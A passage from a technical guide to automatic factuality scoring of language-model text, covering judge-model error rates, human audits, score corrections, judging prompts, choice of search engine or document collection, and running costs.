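On ExpertQA, the two judges have nearly the same slope, about 0.2, but at a true precision of 60%, GPT-4-turbo would report 60% and Bespoke-7B 45%. The results differ even more between datasets than between judges. GPT-4-turbo accepts about one in seven false claims from the ChatGPT responses and about five in seven from the news summaries. Its error rates on one of these datasets therefore can't be used to correct a score on another.

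Much of this variation seems to depend on wording. Godbole and Jia measured how many of the two-word sequences in a claim also appear in the document. Judges tended to accept false claims with high overlap, and they rejected true claims more often when the overlap was low. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the false claims with high overlap. A subject model that rephrases facts could therefore score lower than an equally accurate one that repeats familiar phrasing.

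The amount of text a judge reads at once also affects its verdicts. When Godbole and Jia made Bespoke-7B read long documents in pieces of about 500 tokens, it became stricter, because some claims combine facts from distant parts of a document and no single piece supports them. On claims taken from Wikipedia, the share of true claims it accepted fell from 84% to 64%. Evaluators that give the judge only search snippets or a few short passages probably have a similar problem.

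The judges' errors affected rankings less than these error rates might suggest. In the eight datasets with enough subject models to compare, GPT-4-turbo misjudged about 26% of model pairs and Bespoke-7B about 20%, either by finding a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that they did show. No judge significantly favoured the worse model of a pair, but this is limited reassurance because many of the subject models had similar scores and the samples were small.

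Amatya and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the judge that grades short answers against a reference answer instead of retrieved evidence. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. The two models that training had damaged stayed far behind under both judges, so a change of judge is unlikely to hide a 20-point difference. But it can easily hide a 2-point one. The best trained model's lead over the untrained model shrank from 1.9 points with GPT-4o to 0.5 with gpt-oss-120b.

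### What a human audit can establish

Measuring a judge's error rates requires people to label a sample of the claims it judged. Amatya and colleagues did this for VeriScore's labels in their 2026 comparison of training methods. They sampled 300 claims, 50 from each of six models, and two team members labelled them independently without seeing the automatic labels. Both saw the sentence each claim came from and up to ten web search results, and had to judge from that evidence alone. For biographies, they also gave a separate label based on up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article. They agreed that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all, which is an extraction error that a better judge would not fix.

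VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84% of claims. The annotators agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore was therefore too strict, and Amatya and colleagues conclude that the precision it reports is, if anything, an underestimate.

The 84% covers only the 203 claims on which the annotators gave the same label, which are presumably the easier ones. The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both had labelled. VeriScore agreed with one annotator 80% of the time and with the other 75%.

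The sample also contained equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected, and equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant ones. Real texts don't have that mix, so the agreement rate would be different on all claims. The 97% and 65% measure how often the judge's labels are right, so they are different from s and f, which measure how often the judge accepts a claim given the claim's true label.

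Suppose that VeriScore accepts 400 of 1,000 claims, close to the 43% it accepted in the untrained model's biographies, and that the audit's percentages apply.

| | Truly supported | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepts | 388 | 12 | 400 |
| VeriScore rejects | 210 | 390 | 600 |
| Total | 598 | 402 | 1,000 |

The measured precision is 40%, while the true precision is about 60%. The judge accepts 388 of 598 true claims (s = 0.65) and 12 of 402 false ones (f = 0.03). Overall agreement is 78%, not 84%. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that the hard claims and the artificial share of irrelevant claims make no difference. But an underestimate of around 20 percentage points would matter far more to most readers than the gaps between the models in the study.

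The audit also covered the same judge reading Wikipedia passages instead of search results. The annotators agreed with 76% of its decisions to accept a claim and 78% of its decisions to reject one. Error rates therefore depend on both the judge and its evidence, so changing the source (the subject of the next section) requires a new audit.

What annotators are allowed to read also affects which errors their labels reveal. Min and colleagues let theirs consult all of English Wikipedia, so their labels also reveal search failures. When they examined 30 errors by the ChatGPT judge, 70% involved claims for which the retrieved passages held no direct evidence. Another 17% were due to distracting passages, and only 3% were plain misjudgements made when the judge had the right passage. A stronger judge model would probably have avoided few of these errors. Amatya and colleagues limited their annotators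 to retrieved search results and Wikipedia passages, so the disagreements they found are mainly about how to interpret evidence.

### Correcting a score in practice

Godbole and Jia found that the correction formula often makes results worse, even when an audit has supplied s and f. They took texts by six models from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries based on supplied documents. They estimated Bespoke-7B's error rates on one model's texts, applied the correction to the other five models' texts, and repeated this for each model.

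They also tried adjusting the judge itself. Bespoke-7B scores each claim from 0 to 1 and normally accepts those above 0.5. They instead moved this threshold until the judge's average matched the human average on the labelled texts. The table gives the mean error in percentage points for the other five models.

| Texts | No adjustment | Correction formula | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
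| Answers to MARCO questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Descriptions from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula helped on one kind of text and hurt on three, while the adjusted threshold helped on all four. Choosing the threshold that maximised balanced accuracy was always worse than making no adjustment, which makes sense because balanced accuracy doesn't measure whether the two kinds of error cancel out.

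The formula did worst when the labelled texts came from GPT-3.5-turbo, the most accurate of the six models. The formula's mean error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries rose to 65.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo had made too few false claims for a reliable estimate of f. Godbole and Jia advise against using the best model as the source of labelled texts.

Even a decent-sized audit leaves a lot of uncertainty in the corrected precision. Suppose an audit of 100 true and 100 false claims finds that the lenient judge accepts 95% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. A measured score of 0.65 then corrects to a precision of 0.60, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points either way from the audit alone. A judge whose two acceptance rates were closer together would need a larger audit for the same margin.

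Adjusting the threshold also doesn't make the slope equal to 1. It makes the errors cancel at the precision of the labelled texts, so scores for much better or much worse subject models will still be biased towards that precision. For most users, the practical course is to label some claims from every subject model and publish the uncorrected score alongside the audit results. A corrected score is worth adding only if the audit includes plenty of false claims from each model.

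When the sample is balanced by the judge's label, as in the VeriScore audit, the user has to weight each group to match its real share of the claims before calculating s and f. The annotators should not see the judge's labels, since people tend to agree with an answer they have been shown.

### What the judging prompt has to settle

**The form of the question.** FActScore prompts the judge model with a simple "True or False?" question. Min and colleagues compared this with a more elaborate method, in which the model turns the claim into a question, answers it from the passages and compares the answer with the claim. With Inst-LLaMA as judge, the simple prompt had higher F1 scores for individual labels on all three subject models (78.9, 71.4 and 69.2, against 65.3, 58.2 and 47.3). The questions generated by the elaborate method were often too vague. For the true claim that Samuel Oboh is an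 architect, the model generated a question about what his job was, answered "Vice President" and rejected the claim, although he was both.

A judge prompted with "True or False?" isn't told to check whether the passages support the claim, so it may answer from memory when they don't address it. The ChatGPT judge's errors are consistent with this, since most were wrongly accepted claims and most lacked direct evidence. Asking explicitly whether the passages support the claim is closer to what the score is meant to measure. That wording may also make the judge reject more true claims, so it is worth comparing the two prompts on a labelled sample.

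**Undecided claims.** A judge with only two labels must assign one of them to claims that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. A third label keeps these claims separate, but the scoring rule must still determine how they count. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) show in *LLMpedia* how much this choice matters. They had GPT-5-mini generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and used GPT-4.1-nano to judge claims from a sample. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% undecided.

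If undecided claims count against the text, as they do in VeriScore, precision is 68%. Dropping them gives 68.4/(68.4 + 1.2), or about 98%. This avoids penalizing a model for facts that Wikipedia omits, but it also lets a model invent details without penalty if nobody has written about them. Publishing the shares of supported, refuted and undecided claims lets readers calculate either score.

The "refuted" label deserves less trust than the others. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of the judge's labels on Wikipedia-covered subjects, 33 of each kind, and the reviewer counted only 24 refuted claims to the judge's 33. The reviewer saw the judge's answer before agreeing or disagreeing, so the check may be too favourable to the judge. So many claims were undecided that moderate errors would not change the main finding.

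Human annotators also disagree about borderline claims. Min and colleagues had two people label a tenth of their data, and the pairs agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. About 70% of the disagreements they analysed came from debatable judgments rather than carelessness. One claim was that the cricketer Jack Leach made his Test debut in March 2018. Wikipedia gave 16 March as the date England called him up and listed him as playing in the second Test, but didn't give a date for that match. Whether this supports the claim depends on how much inference the checker allows.

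The prompt should state a rule for such cases. The instructions that Amatya and colleagues wrote for their annotators are a useful model:

- The evidence supports a claim if it states or clearly implies every part, including names, dates, numbers and places.
- The evidence goes against a claim if it contradicts any part.
- The label is "cannot tell" if the evidence covers only some of the claim, conflicts with itself or concerns another person with the same name.

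The rule about parts matters more for VeriScore's longer claims than for FActScore's short ones, because a longer claim has more places to fail.

**Reading the answer.** The program can compare the probabilities the judge assigns to "True" and "False", or search the judge's written reply for one of those words. Min and colleagues compared probabilities where they could, but searched ChatGPT's replies because it did not provide probabilities. Lage and Ostermann wrote code for both methods but searched the written replies in all their experiments.

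Reading the label from the judge's text is error-prone because the program takes the first "True" or "False" it finds. If the judge begins by repeating the question "True or False?", the program records the claim as true. Lage and Ostermann added instructions to discourage long replies. For a model that reasons before it answers, the prompt should ask for the label in a fixed place, and the program should read only that. The program should also count how many replies have no readable label, since marking them "not supported" by default would lower the score without the user noticing.

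Probabilities avoid the parsing problem and let users adjust the threshold. They also show which claims were close calls, which are good candidates for human review. If the service returns only text, the correction formula is the main remaining way to adjust for errors, with the drawbacks described above.

### Judges from the subject model's own family

When language models grade whole essays, a common worry is that they favour writing like their own. Claim-by-claim scoring gives a judge less opportunity to do this, because it is given short statements in the extractor's wording. But a judge could still accept another model's false claim if both models learned it from similar training data. This is most likely when the retrieved passages don't address the claim.

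The results from Min and colleagues allow a rough check of whether a judge favours its own developer's models, although they did not design the experiment for it. The ChatGPT judge with passages overrated its own biographies by 6.8 points and PerplexityAI's by 0.8. This gap is weak evidence of favouritism, because Inst-LLaMA, which comes from another developer, overrated ChatGPT's biographies by 17.1 points. When the two judges are compared on each subject model, ChatGPT gave InstructGPT about 9 points less than Inst-LLaMA did, itself about 10 points less, and PerplexityAI about the same. A preference for OpenAI's models would produce the opposite pattern.

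Shared beliefs should matter most when the judge sees no passages. In that setting, ChatGPT as judge gave higher scores than Inst-LLaMA did, by 32.5 points for InstructGPT, 39.6 for ChatGPT and 38.0 for PerplexityAI. Again, the two OpenAI models gained no clear advantage from having an OpenAI judge. This evidence is limited because it comes from only two judges, both from 2023, and PerplexityAI may have used an OpenAI model too, which would weaken the comparison.

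Godbole and Jia report that, on summaries of recent news, GPT-4-turbo overstated the lowest error rate among the small open models by 7.3 points, but the lowest among the larger models by only 0.8. The larger models were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so size and family changed together, and the gap is not clear evidence that GPT-4-turbo favoured models from its own family. It may instead have had more trouble judging the smaller models' writing.

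A proper test of whether judges favor models from their own family needs at least two judges and two subject models from the same two families, with human labels for the claims. If judge A accepts more of family A's false claims than judge B does, judge A may just be more lenient. Family preference would make this difference larger for family A's false claims than for family B's. Analyzing the claims that the evidence does not address separately from the rest would then indicate whether shared beliefs are the likely cause.

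Someone without the time for such a test can use a judge from a model family that is not in the comparison, or score everything with two unrelated judges. Min and colleagues recommend running both of their best judges on a new subject model and reporting the correlation between the scores. Evaluators should also report the scores, because two judges' scores can correlate perfectly even when one judge rates every model 15 points higher.

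## Choosing the search engine or document collection

A score depends on the extractor and the judge, but also on where the program searches, how it words its queries and how much of each result it passes to the judge.

### One claim under two evidence sources

Hibo Wardere's memoir, the example from the first section, appears on Google Books but not on Wikipedia. A model-written biography might mention the book, and the extractor would then return the claim that Wardere wrote it.

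With web search, the program sends a query to a search service and passes the titles and snippets of the first results to the judge. If those results include the Google Books listing, the title and the author's name are enough for the judge to label the claim supported. FActScore's method instead gives the judge five passages from Wardere's Wikipedia article. None mentions the book, so the judge labels the claim not supported. Each label is correct for the evidence the judge was given.

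Whether a web search finds the listing depends on its settings, starting with the query. FActScore's code combines the person's name with the claim. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses GPT-3.5-turbo to write a query, and the model can write a second one after seeing the first results. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses Loki, an open-source fact-checker that generates its own queries, with GPT-5.4-mini and Google. Saeed and Razniewski search for the subject's name alone, so that the wording of the article being scored can't influence which evidence comes back.

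A search for Wardere's name alone would probably return general pages about her and could miss the listing. Adding the book's title makes a match more likely. However, a specific query can also make a false claim look supported, because it is more likely to return pages that repeat the same error.

The program then needs a limit on how many results to keep. If the listing is twelfth and the limit is ten, the judge never receives it. A higher limit is more likely to include the evidence, but it also adds irrelevant passages, which caused some of the ChatGPT judge's errors described in the previous section. Raising the limit could therefore raise or lower the score, so it is worth testing two limits on a sample of saved claims.

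Snippets create a similar problem. A snippet might show the book's title and author but not its publication year. A short claim about authorship would still pass, but a VeriScore-style claim that included the year would fail unless the program opened the page. Full pages contain more evidence, but the program may have to split them into pieces, and Godbole and Jia found that splitting made one judge stricter.

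### How much search results change

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, measured how much the first page of results changes with the search settings. They used rank-biased overlap, which compares two ranked lists of links. It calculates the share of links the lists have in common up to each rank, then averages those shares with weights that shrink by 10% per rank. Identical lists score 1 and lists with no links in common score 0.

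| What differed between the two searches | Queries | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same Google search, run twice) | 100 | 0.86 |
| City (Newark or Austin) | 100 | 0.84 |
| Device (phone or desktop) | 100 | 0.79 |
| Small edit to the wording | 200 | 0.74 |
| Search service (Google or Bing) | 100 | 0.14 |

Edits to the query that kept its meaning, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark, changed the results more than switching devices did. So if the query contains the claim, an extractor that words the claim slightly differently on a second run will also change the evidence. The effect of location looks small, but both cities are in the United States, so the result is weak evidence about searches from different countries.

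Changing the search service had by far the largest effect. An overlap of 0.14 between Google and Bing is a good reason to expect their factuality scores to differ, but it doesn't prove that they do. The measure compares links, and two different pages can support the same claim. For example, one service might return Wardere's Google Books listing and the other a bookshop's page for the same book. The queries were also ordinary searches rather than claims from an extractor. Anyone planning to switch services should first test the change directly on a sample, keeping the saved claims and the judge the same.

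The same applies when the judge searches through a tool built into the model. Grossman and colleagues compared ordinary Google results with the sources that Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved using Google Search. The average overlap across 7,439 queries was only 0.21, even though Google runs both. Gemini never cited the film database IMDb or 21 popular publishers that appeared regularly in ordinary results, including Reuters, the BBC and Nature. All of these sites block a Google crawler called Google-Extended, and blocking it lets them keep their content out of Gemini's answers. An evaluator that used Gemini's search tool could therefore miss evidence for an actor's film credits that an ordinary Google search would find.

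### Web search compared with the subject's own Wikipedia article

Amatya and colleagues changed the evidence source while keeping the claims and the judge the same. They rechecked the claims that VeriScore had extracted from the biographies in their comparison of training methods against each person's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The program split the article into 25-word windows and ranked them with BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rarer words more weight.

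The untrained model's average precision fell 21 points, from 0.351 with web search to 0.140 with the article. With web search, the gap between the best and worst of the models that wrote full-length biographies was 7 points, a third as large.

The two sources gave the same verdict on 73% of the untrained model's claims, which makes them sound more alike than they are. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while nearly all the claims that the articles supported also had web support. Combining these figures with the average claim counts gives a rough breakdown of 100 of the untrained model's claims:

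| | Article supports | Article does not support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search supports | 17 | 26 | 43 |
| Web search does not support | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

(The totals are higher than the published precisions because the table pools all claims, whereas the published figures average the precision of each biography.)

Most of the agreement comes from claims that neither source supports. Of the 44 claims that at least one source supports, both support only 17. Nearly all the disagreements are in the same direction, as in the Wardere example.

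The judge's mistakes probably don't explain the difference. The human audit in the previous section checked the labels the judge assigned using each source. If the audit's percentages apply to these totals, the true precision would be about 62% with web search and 32% with the article, an even wider gap. This is only a rough check, given the audit's limits.

The change of source also affected the ranking. With web search, two of the trained models, FLAME and FactGRPO, had slightly lower precision than the untrained model, at 0.338 and 0.342. With the Wikipedia article, both scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A team that used only the article would therefore have reported an improvement from FactGRPO that web search did not show. With both sources, KnowRL scored significantly below the untrained model, and FAITH, whose biographies are usually only a few words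 long, had the highest precision.

Part of the reversal may come from claims that are true but irrelevant. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then described garden designers in general. Web search supports the claim that garden designers consider the climate, but Suarez's own article is unlikely to mention it. The untrained model also makes irrelevant claims, and its score seems to depend on them more. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims but still used web search as the source, precision fell from 0.351 to 0.283 for the untrained model, but only to 0.294 for FLAME and 0.301 for FactGRPO. This puts the three models in the same order as the Wikipedia check. Checking claims against a single article may therefore partly filter for relevance, which could be useful but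 is different from testing accuracy more strictly.

### A replacement that seemed to make little difference

Huang and Chen reached a very different conclusion in 2024. They developed FactAlign, another of the five training methods in the comparison, and evaluated it using SAFE's procedure on prompts from LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics that SAFE's developers had released. To save money, they replaced Google with a search index of 33 million Wikipedia passages from December 2021. The program made at most two searches per claim and kept the three best passages from each, so the judge read up to six passages per claim.

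They report that the change had "very little impact on the evaluation outcome" in preliminary experiments, citing correlations of 0.93 with SAFE's counts of supported claims and 0.82 with its counts of unsupported ones.

High correlations between counts don't show that the scores are close. If Google supported 80% of the claims in every answer and Wikipedia supported 50%, the counts of supported claims would correlate perfectly across answers with different numbers of claims, but the scores would differ by 30 percentage points.

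| Answer | Claims | Supported by Google | Supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 48 | 30 |

The supported counts from the two sources have a correlation of exactly 1, as do the unsupported counts, yet precision is 0.80 with one source and 0.50 with the other. Longer answers have more claims of both kinds whichever source the program uses, so differences in length alone can produce a high correlation. The correlations therefore can't establish that the two sources gave similar scores in Huang and Chen's experiments, though they may well have. A better check would compare the two sources on average precision, and then on the difference between subject models.

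Amatya and colleagues later made the second of these comparisons by scoring the released FactAlign model and the model it was trained from, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 190 prompts. FactAlign's F1@100 was higher by 2.68 points with web search (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.15) and by 3.13 points with a rebuilt version of the December 2021 index. The second figure is well inside the interval for the first, so there is no sign that the choice of source affected the gain. They don't report the F1@100 levels with the index, so we can't tell from this test whether the scores themselves changed.

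### Why a gain can stay the same when the scores change

For a given text, let D be the number of claims that only the web supports minus the number that only Wikipedia supports. Then

S(web) = S(Wikipedia) + D

and the difference between two subject models is

gain(web) = gain(Wikipedia) + D(second model) − D(first model)

where each gain is the second model's supported count minus the first's. Changing the source shifts each model's supported count by that model's own D. The gain changes only if D differs between the models.

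The published averages for FactAlign could illustrate this for F1@100. When S is below K, the score is 2S/(T + K). The original model averaged 46.00 claims per answer, and FactAlign averaged 45.22. The first row below uses the number of claims supported by web search. The second shows a hypothetical case in which Wikipedia supports ten fewer claims for each model.

| Evidence source | Supported, original | Supported, FactAlign | F1@100, original | F1@100, FactAlign | Gain |
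|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 30.54 | 32.39 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 2.8 |
| Wikipedia (hypothetical) | 20.54 | 22.39 | 28.1 | 30.8 | 2.7 |

Both scores fall by almost 14 points, but the gain barely changes. (The first row differs slightly from the published results because it applies the formula to average counts rather than averaging the scores of individual answers.)

On the biographies, switching from web search to Wikipedia lowered the two models' precision by different amounts. The untrained model's precision fell by 0.211, while FactGRPO's fell by less than 0.202, from 0.342 to above 0.140. The untrained model had led by only 0.009 with web search, so FactGRPO's smaller drop reversed the ranking.

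Of the two Wikipedia tests, the biography test searched only the subject's own article, while the FactAlign test searched passages from all of Wikipedia. In the Ylona Garcia example from the first section, annotators marked "Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show" as irrelevant to her biography. Her own article might not describe the programme, but a search of all Wikipedia could find an article that does. The FactAlign test also used ColBERT-v2, a language-model-based retriever that can match a claim to a passage with different wording. BM25 relies on shared words, and with 25-word windows, the evidence for a longer claim can be split between two passages.

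The two tests also used different texts, with one using biographies of named people, many of them obscure, and the other using questions about many subjects. The small effect in one test is therefore compatible with the large effect in the other, and neither is a general estimate of the effect of replacing web search with Wikipedia. Huang and Chen list the quality of the retriever and the coverage of the collection as limitations of their method.

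### Sources for medical answers

In the MedScore experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same judge, Mistral Small 3, to check the chatbot's medical answers against two sources. One was the doctor's reply that the chatbot had rewritten. The other was a collection of medical research abstracts, reference articles and textbooks, from which the program retrieved the five best passages for each claim.

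| Extractor | Doctor's reply | Medical collection |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| MedScore's prompt | 93.4% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore's trained model | 94.4% | 65.2% |

Changing the source moved the score by 29 to 36 points, depending on the extractor, but the two columns measure different things. Checking claims against the doctor's reply shows whether the chatbot kept to the text it was rewriting. If the doctor had made a mistake and the chatbot repeated it, the claim would count as supported. The reply also supports personal remarks such as "I spoke to your doctor". A score of 93% is therefore good evidence that the chatbot rewrote the reply faithfully, but not that its claims are medically accurate.

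The medical collection comes closer to testing accuracy, but its lower scores don't mean that a third or more of the claims were wrong. Huang and colleagues examined the judge's output and found that it wrongly rejected claims mainly for lack of relevant passages. The claims it wrongly accepted were often vague and matched many passages.

A larger collection isn't always better. The original version of the medical collection included Wikipedia, but Huang and colleagues removed it because searches sometimes returned plots from medical films and television programmes. A judge could then accept a claim because it matched a fictional plot.

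In the test without passages, described in the section on extractors, GPT-4o accepted 70.5% of the claims from MedScore's prompt and OpenBioLLM accepted 95.1%. These figures don't isolate the effect of removing the evidence, because the judge also changed.

### When Wikipedia gives the higher score

Checking claims against Wikipedia sometimes gives scores at least as high as checking them against the web. For each of the 1,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles, Saeed and Razniewski scored two AI-written encyclopedia articles on the same subject, one written by GPT-5-mini from memory and one taken from Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. They checked both against Wikipedia and then against 133 selected websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies.

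| Articles | Evidence source | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Selected websites | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Grokipedia | Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Grokipedia | Selected websites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |

Wikipedia probably did better here because the most-edited articles tend to be long and detailed. The program also retrieved the whole Wikipedia article but at most three pages from the selected sites, so the amount of evidence differed as well as its source.

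GPT-5-mini led with both sources, but its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9. Almost all of the change came from claims that moved between "supported" and "undecided". The refuted share hardly changed, so without undecided claims, GPT-5-mini's precision would be about 99% with either source. Dropping undecided claims makes a score less sensitive to gaps in the evidence, but has the drawback described in the previous section.

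Sources are harder to compare on less famous subjects because each may lack evidence on some of them. In a random sample of 1,000 subjects from GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, Wikipedia had articles on 567, and the selected sites had usable evidence on 779. The average share of supported claims was 68.4% with Wikipedia and 56.5% with the selected sites. Each average excludes subjects for which the source had no evidence, so the two averages cover different sets of articles, and the 12-point gap can't be attributed to the source alone. A fair comparison would use only subjects that both sources cover and report how many subjects that excludes.

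### Live search, selected websites or a fixed collection

An evaluator can search the live web, restrict the search to selected sites, or use a stored collection such as a dated copy of Wikipedia.

| | Live web search | Selected websites | Fixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Widest, but includes unreliable pages | Limited to the chosen sites | Limited to the stored documents |
| Freshness | Current on the day of the run | Current, if the sites are up to date | Ends on the date of the copy |
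| Repeatability | Results can differ between runs | The list can stay fixed, but pages and rankings can change | The same passages, if the retriever is also fixed |
| Risk of finding the scored text | Highest | Low, if the list excludes copies and AI-written sites | None, if the copy is older than the text |

Live search suits texts on a wide range of topics, including recent events. Apart from poor repeatability, its main weakness is that the judge may read a page that is wrong. Grossman and colleagues searched Google for what individual American politicians were known for and looked up the retrieved sites in a database of credibility ratings. The database covered about half of the results, and 10.6% of those had a medium or low rating. Restricting the search to a list of selected sites removes many such pages, but also removes reliable pages on sites left off the list. Of the 433 subjects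 in the random sample without a Wikipedia article, 28% also had no usable evidence on the 133 selected sites.

An outdated source can lead the evaluator to accept a false claim or reject a true one. In the Olympics example from the first section, the December 2021 Wikipedia index would support the outdated answer, Tokyo, while an up-to-date web search would contradict it. The same index can't support a true claim about the Paris Games. An old collection therefore favours subject models whose knowledge is equally old, and may hide a newer model's improvement. The collection's age matters much less when all the prompts concern settled history.

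Repeatability is the strongest argument for a fixed collection. Bang and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from openly available resources so that other people can reproduce the results. Reproducing them also requires the same retriever and passage length, because changing either can select different evidence from the same copy of Wikipedia. A live search is repeatable only if researchers store the search results, which also protects against the service closing.

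The problem in the last row of the table is likely to grow. Amatya and colleagues have published their model-written biographies for other researchers to use, and warn that they contain false claims about real people. If a search engine indexes them, a later evaluation could retrieve the biography it is scoring and treat it as evidence, so every claim in it would appear to be supported. Other AI-written pages can cause the same error less directly. Grossman and colleagues found that, for questions about politicians, Gemini cited Grokipedia more often than ordinary Google Search did.

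To guard against this kind of circular evidence, Saeed and Razniewski searched for the subject's name without any wording from the article, and when they used the selected websites, they blocked Wikipedia and sites that copy it. Someone who uses live search can block the sites where the scored texts appear, along with known AI-written encyclopedias, and should inspect any result that shares long passages with the text. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because copies can appear on sites that nobody has listed.

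A search index of all of Wikipedia is a sensible default for repeated comparisons of subject models on well-documented topics. For biographies, the person's article alone is reasonable if the aim is to count only claims that it supports. Live search is better when the texts cover obscure or recent subjects and the user wants to know how many claims a reader could confirm online. Specialist topics such as medicine need a collection that someone with relevant knowledge has checked. Price also limits the choice, since a paid search service may charge for every claim.

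Whichever source is chosen, it helps to check a sample of each subject model's saved claims against a second source, using the same judge. For each source, the user can then count the claims supported by only that source, as in the table of 100 claims above, and subtract one share from the other. If the shares differ by 25 percentage points for one subject model and 20 for another, changing the source moves the models' difference in pooled precision by 5 points, so a published lead of less than 5 points depends on the choice of source.

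Anyone who publishes a score should name the search service or dated collection, the retriever, and any blocked sites. They should also state how the program forms its queries, how many results it keeps, and whether the judge is given snippets or full pages. For live search, they should also report the search dates and the location and device settings.

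## Estimating and reducing the cost

An evaluator has three running costs: model calls that extract claims, searches for evidence, and model calls that judge claims. For N texts with an average of c claims each, the total is

cost = N × e + N × c × (q × s + j)

where e is the cost of extracting the claims from one text, q is the number of searches per claim, s is the price of a search and j is the cost of judging one claim. The second term grows with the number of claims, so the choice of extractor affects the bill as well as the score. In the prompt comparison by Wanner and colleagues, the finest prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, which would more than double the cost of searching and judging.

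### A budget for 490 biographies

Suppose a user wants to score 490 biographies with an average of 27.6 claims, or 13,524 claims in all. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- The program runs one search per claim at $0.75 per 1,000 searches. Rajendhran and colleagues used this rate in 2025 for Serper, a service that returns Google results.
- Extraction takes 7,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per biography. Judging takes 600 input and 90 output tokens per claim.
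- A cheap model costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens. An expensive one costs 25 times as much, $5 and $20. These are round figures for illustration, and a user should replace them with the provider's prices on the day.

The token counts come from *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which measured VeriScore running with GPT-4o-mini. VeriScore used about 26,800 input tokens, 3,900 output tokens and 45 model calls for an average response with 34 claims. The budget assumes that all the calls were the same size.

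| Item | Calculation | Cheap judge | Expensive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, cheap model | 490 × $0.0022 | $1.08 | $1.08 |
| Search | 13,524 × $0.00075 | $10.14 | $10.14 |
| Judging | 13,524 × $0.000192 or $0.0048 | $2.60 | $64.92 |
| Total | | $13.82 | $76.14 |

Search accounts for 73% of the first total and 13% of the second. The main way to save money is therefore to spend less on search when the judge is cheap, and less on the judge when it is expensive.

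*PeopleSearchBench* (2026) reports costs that follow the same pattern as the first column. It compares services that find people matching a description, such as engineers in a given city. Its evaluator uses web search and a cheap Gemini model to check each person against the criteria in the query. Search cost $89.40, judging $12.60 and extracting the criteria $0.24. Search cost about half a cent per check if every service returned the maximum of 15 people per query, and more if they returned fewer. At half a cent per search, the 13,524 claims above would cost $68 to search instead of $10.

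The judging cost depends just as much on the prompt. If the expensive judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each label, judging costs $311 instead of $65. Worked examples also raise the cost, because the program resends them with every claim. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 scoring 400 GPT-4o responses with the prompted version of VeriScore, or about $2.60 per response. Searches could account for very little of that, since even 10,000 would have cost $7.50 at Serper's 2025 rate. The main cause was probably the prompts, because the extraction prompt contained 10 or 13 worked examples, which the program repeated for each sentence, and the examples in the judging prompt included search results.

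A trial run on 20 texts will show the actual token counts. It would cost about $3 with the expensive judge in the table, $13 if that judge also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per claim, and $52 at the prompted VeriScore's price per response.

### The cost of checking by hand

Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies, which came to $4 per text. Each text contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the subject model, so one claim cost about 10 to 15 cents. At $4 each, the 6,500 biographies that they scored automatically would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. (The paper's conclusion gives $65,000, which doesn't fit the price per text.)

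Checking the 490 biographies by hand would cost $1,960 at $4 each, about 140 times as much as the run with the cheap judge. But $4 pays for only 10 to 16 minutes of work at those wages. Medical or legal texts would need specialists, who charge more and would probably take longer.

The prompted VeriScore run cost $2.60 per response, about two thirds of what Min and colleagues paid human annotators, so automation alone doesn't guarantee a large saving.

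### Small models trained to extract and judge

To avoid bills of that size, Song and colleagues trained the two small open models described in the first section. These don't need worked examples in the prompt, and anyone with a suitable graphics processor can run them without paying for each call. On one processor, extracting claims from 400 GPT-4o responses took about four hours, and judging 10,000 claims took about two. At those speeds, the 490 biographies would take at most eight hours, and search would cost $10.

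The loss of accuracy is harder to determine. The earlier section on extractors covers the differences between GPT-4 and the Mistral model that replaced it. For the trained judge, Song and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.841 on 320 human-labelled claims, but their results table lists that figure for GPT-4o with a prompt and doesn't include the trained judge. The table shows little difference among large models. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model they didn't train further, scored 0.817.

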